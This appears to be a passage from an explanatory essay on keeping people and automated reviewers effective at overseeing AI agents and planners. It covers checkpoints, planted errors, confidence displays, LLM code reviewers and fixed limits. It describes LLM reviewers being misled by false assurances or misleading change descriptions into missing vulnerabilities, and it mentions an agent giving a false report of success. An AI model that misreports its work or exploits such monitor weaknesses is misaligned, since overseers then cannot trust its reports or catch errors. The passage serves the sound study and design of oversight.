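The evidence that people became less careful with the more reliable computer is weaker. With the detailed display, they rejected 76% of the wrong advice when the computer was 65% reliable and 65% when it was 90% reliable. The reported p-value of 0.02 for this difference seems to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.04. The broader test of whether the effect of reliability depended on the display was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether participants had ignored the extra detail or looked at it without understanding it.

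Results from other experiments are mixed. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, nine of which measured situation awareness. Some of those nine found an improvement and others found no effect. Only two of the experiments found that displaying more information increased workload. Twelve used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

The review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. These are closer to the problem of supervising a long plan. When displays showed the automation's activity next to the components it controlled, operators responded faster to disturbances and detected more deviations in the process. In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate screens listed its past, current and upcoming actions. These screens brought no clear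 benefit when something went wrong, and operators detected fewer deviations and verified less information with the screens than without them.

The screens may have drawn the operators' attention away from the plant. A list of completed steps shows that the agent is following its plan, but not whether the plant is responding as expected. For the delivery operator, a progress bar for the route would have the same weakness. Showing the robot's actual arrival time beside the predicted one would be more useful.

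### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A planner could also display its confidence in each route, so that the operator knows which routes to check. However, information about reliability can increase reliance as well as reduce it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for identifying combat targets, in which people who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more than people who did not. Greater reliance is desirable if the aid is reliable enough to justify it, but it could make a misleading confidence display dangerous.

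Suppose that out of 1,000 routes, 10 have sudden errors and 10 have slow errors, and a check finds 80% of each kind. The planner marks 100 routes as uncertain. These include 9 of the routes with sudden errors but only 1 of those with slow errors, because the planner assigns high confidence to its wrong speed for the canal path.

| What the operator checks | Routes checked | Sudden errors caught | Slow errors caught |
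|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen routes | 300 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Only the routes marked uncertain | 100 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| The marked routes and 200 others chosen at random | 300 | 7.4 | 2.4 |

If the operator checks only the marked routes, she does a third of the work and catches more errors overall, but far fewer slow errors. Her manager would see the improved total and might not notice the loss. If she also checks some high-confidence routes at random, she can catch slow errors again and see whether the planner's confidence is justified.

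The experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed provide little evidence about the effect of showing uncertainty on its own. They all compared displays with less information to displays with more, and the fullest displays often added both uncertainty and predicted outcomes. To measure the effect of showing uncertainty, researchers would have to vary only the uncertainty display and include cases in which the system shows high confidence but is wrong.

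### Checkpoints and fewer approvals

For long runs of AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose saving people's attention for the decisions that need it. An agent could work freely within set limits and ask for approval only before a consequential step. It could also complete a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so that the user can judge them as a whole. The paper draws on earlier research but does not test these proposals. Anthropic's usage data offer some indirect support, since users rejected whole plans far more often than individual requests.

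An operator may approve a whole plan that later goes wrong. To detect this, the system could stop at checkpoints and compare its predictions with what it observes. It could then tell the operator if the forecast she approved has failed, which re-anchoring alone would not do.

Suppose ordinary delays on a sound trip vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of two minutes. The system warns the operator if the robot is more than four minutes late at the tenth, twentieth or thirtieth minute. On a trip with a slow error, the robot is on average two, four and six minutes late at these checkpoints. If the ordinary delays at each checkpoint are independent, the system warns the operator at least ten minutes before the robot reaches the market square on 93% of these trips. It also gives a false warning on about 7% of sound trips. If one trip in 100 has a slow error, only about one in eight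 warnings will be correct. In practice, a delay at one checkpoint often carries over to the next, which would lower both the 93% and the 7%.

The observation has to be independent of the prediction. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot compared two positions continuously, but both came from dead reckoning. A checkpoint that compared a coding agent's plan with the agent's own summary would likewise be of little use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the summary with the raw log of actions, which could expose a false report of success.

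### Planted errors and rotation

Another proposal is to measure a supervisor's detection rate directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the supervisor catches. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command did this with one planted error for each tester. Mitchell and colleagues would also use missed errors as a signal that the supervisor needs a break, a different task or more training.

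Suppose the delivery company plants 50 flawed routes over several months and the operator catches 20. Her detection rate is about 40%, with a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. If she also finds 12 real errors in that time, there were probably about 30 in total, and she missed 18. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the company plants only routes over closed footbridges, it will learn little about slow errors in arrival times. The company must also ensure that the robot never follows a planted route, even if the operator misses the flaw.

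Planted errors could also improve detection by making errors less rare. In the earlier signal detection example with equal costs, an operator using the best threshold caught 5% of flaws when 0.5% of plans were flawed and 17% when 2% were. Adding about 15 flawed plans to every 1,000 would raise the rate from 0.5% to 2%. If the operator adjusted fully to the new rate, she would catch about three times as many real errors, with only one or two more false alarms per 1,000 plans. A test with many planted errors will therefore overestimate how well she detects real errors when none are planted.

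Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may resent planted errors as a form of surveillance. They also warn that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have to meet a target for it. For instance, an operator judged by how many planted errors she catches may learn to recognise them instead of looking for real ones.

Rotating staff through manual work has some experimental support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people monitored automation better after briefly doing the automated task by hand. Changing the person on duty is a different measure and may do less to catch errors that build up slowly. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers took turns on the bridge, but they all relied on the same GPS receiver.

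The table separates what researchers have tried from what they have proposed.

| Remedy for long runs | Basis |
|---|---|
| Limits on unapproved actions, approval of consequential steps, review in batches | Mitchell and colleagues propose these for agents, drawing on earlier research |
| Planted errors | Anthropic used them to measure detection; using misses to trigger breaks or retraining is a proposal |
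| Alternating automated and manual work | An experiment in 1996 found better monitoring afterwards |
| Tracking review times and rejection rates | Mitchell and colleagues adapt this from research on other decision aids |
| Tracking whether users ask for less evidence, or whether an agent's style changes as they tire | Mitchell and colleagues introduce these as new proposals |

People may still be checking a computer's advice even when they review it faster. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the more detailed display cut decision times by a quarter, but people rejected about as much wrong advice from the more reliable computer as before.

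### Automated reviewers

A second AI system can review every step without getting tired, but it may rely too much on other tools, as people do. Liu and Gao tested this with language models that looked for security flaws in code. Each function came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Each model reviewed the same functions with different sets of notes from an analysis program, some of which Liu and Gao had made false. One false note claimed that a line contained a safety check when it did not, a mistake the models could have found by reading the line.

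One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerabilities when given true notes, but 64% when the notes contained false assurances that the code was safe. In a later test of seven more models, false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four.

False alarms did not have the same effect. When a note wrongly claimed that repaired code lacked a check, the DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of the functions, compared with 67% when the notes were true. The false alarm seems to have made the model look for the check and find it, whereas an assurance gave it no such reason to look. An automated reviewer could similarly fail to check the square if the delivery planner reported that it had already confirmed the square was empty.

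Some models resisted false assurances but raised many false alarms. One called 77% of functions vulnerable even when the notes were true, and cleared only 31% of the repaired ones. A reviewer like this catches many errors because it flags most functions, and a person would then have to check those warnings.

Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. A checklist may have reduced accuracy. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, one model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes but only 5 or 6 when it had to work through a list of possible problems. It was more likely to call code safe after finishing the list.

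A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code on its own, then did the review with the false notes marked. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, a gain that could have been due to chance.

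The 11 model configurations came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, so the results may not apply to other companies' models. Liu and Gao also cite conflicting evidence on deliberate deception. In one study, misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. In another, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. An organisation that uses automated reviewers should therefore test them with planted errors too, including errors that another tool has declared safe.

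### Fewer approvals and more machine limits

If people catch few errors and automated reviewers can be misled, a company could rely more on fixed limits on what a system can do. A coding agent without permission to delete shared files cannot delete them, even if its user is too tired to notice the attempt. Mitchell and colleagues support such limits, along with automatic checks of anything that does not require judgement.

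Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. At the 13.6% rejection rate in Anthropic's experiment, a person who has to approve every action would stop about 1.4 of them. If fixed limits block 6 of the 10, the person reviews only the few consequential actions that remain, including the other 4 dangerous ones. If she rejects 17% of those 4, the rate for testers early in a session, she stops about 0.7 more. The total rises from 1.4 to 6.7, almost entirely because of the limits. She would stop most of the other 4 only if reviewing fewer actions improved her attention much more than this example assumes.

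Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that better-aligned AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary, because it depends on future advances that nobody has demonstrated. They also argue that neither testing nor fixed limits can cover every failure, because developers cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. The designers of Uber's self-driving car, for example, had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

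Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents take actions for the user to authorise, rather than returning results for the user to judge as a search engine does. To adapt, people must also discover their mistakes, and they often don't when the errors are slow.

A slow error can also cause a fixed limit to fail. Suppose the delivery company forbids routes through the market square after nine o'clock. If the planner wrongly predicts that the robot will arrive at ten to nine, the route passes the check. The limit works only if the robot also checks the actual time at the edge of the square and stops there if it is past nine. Someone then has to decide whether it should wait, turn back or take another street.
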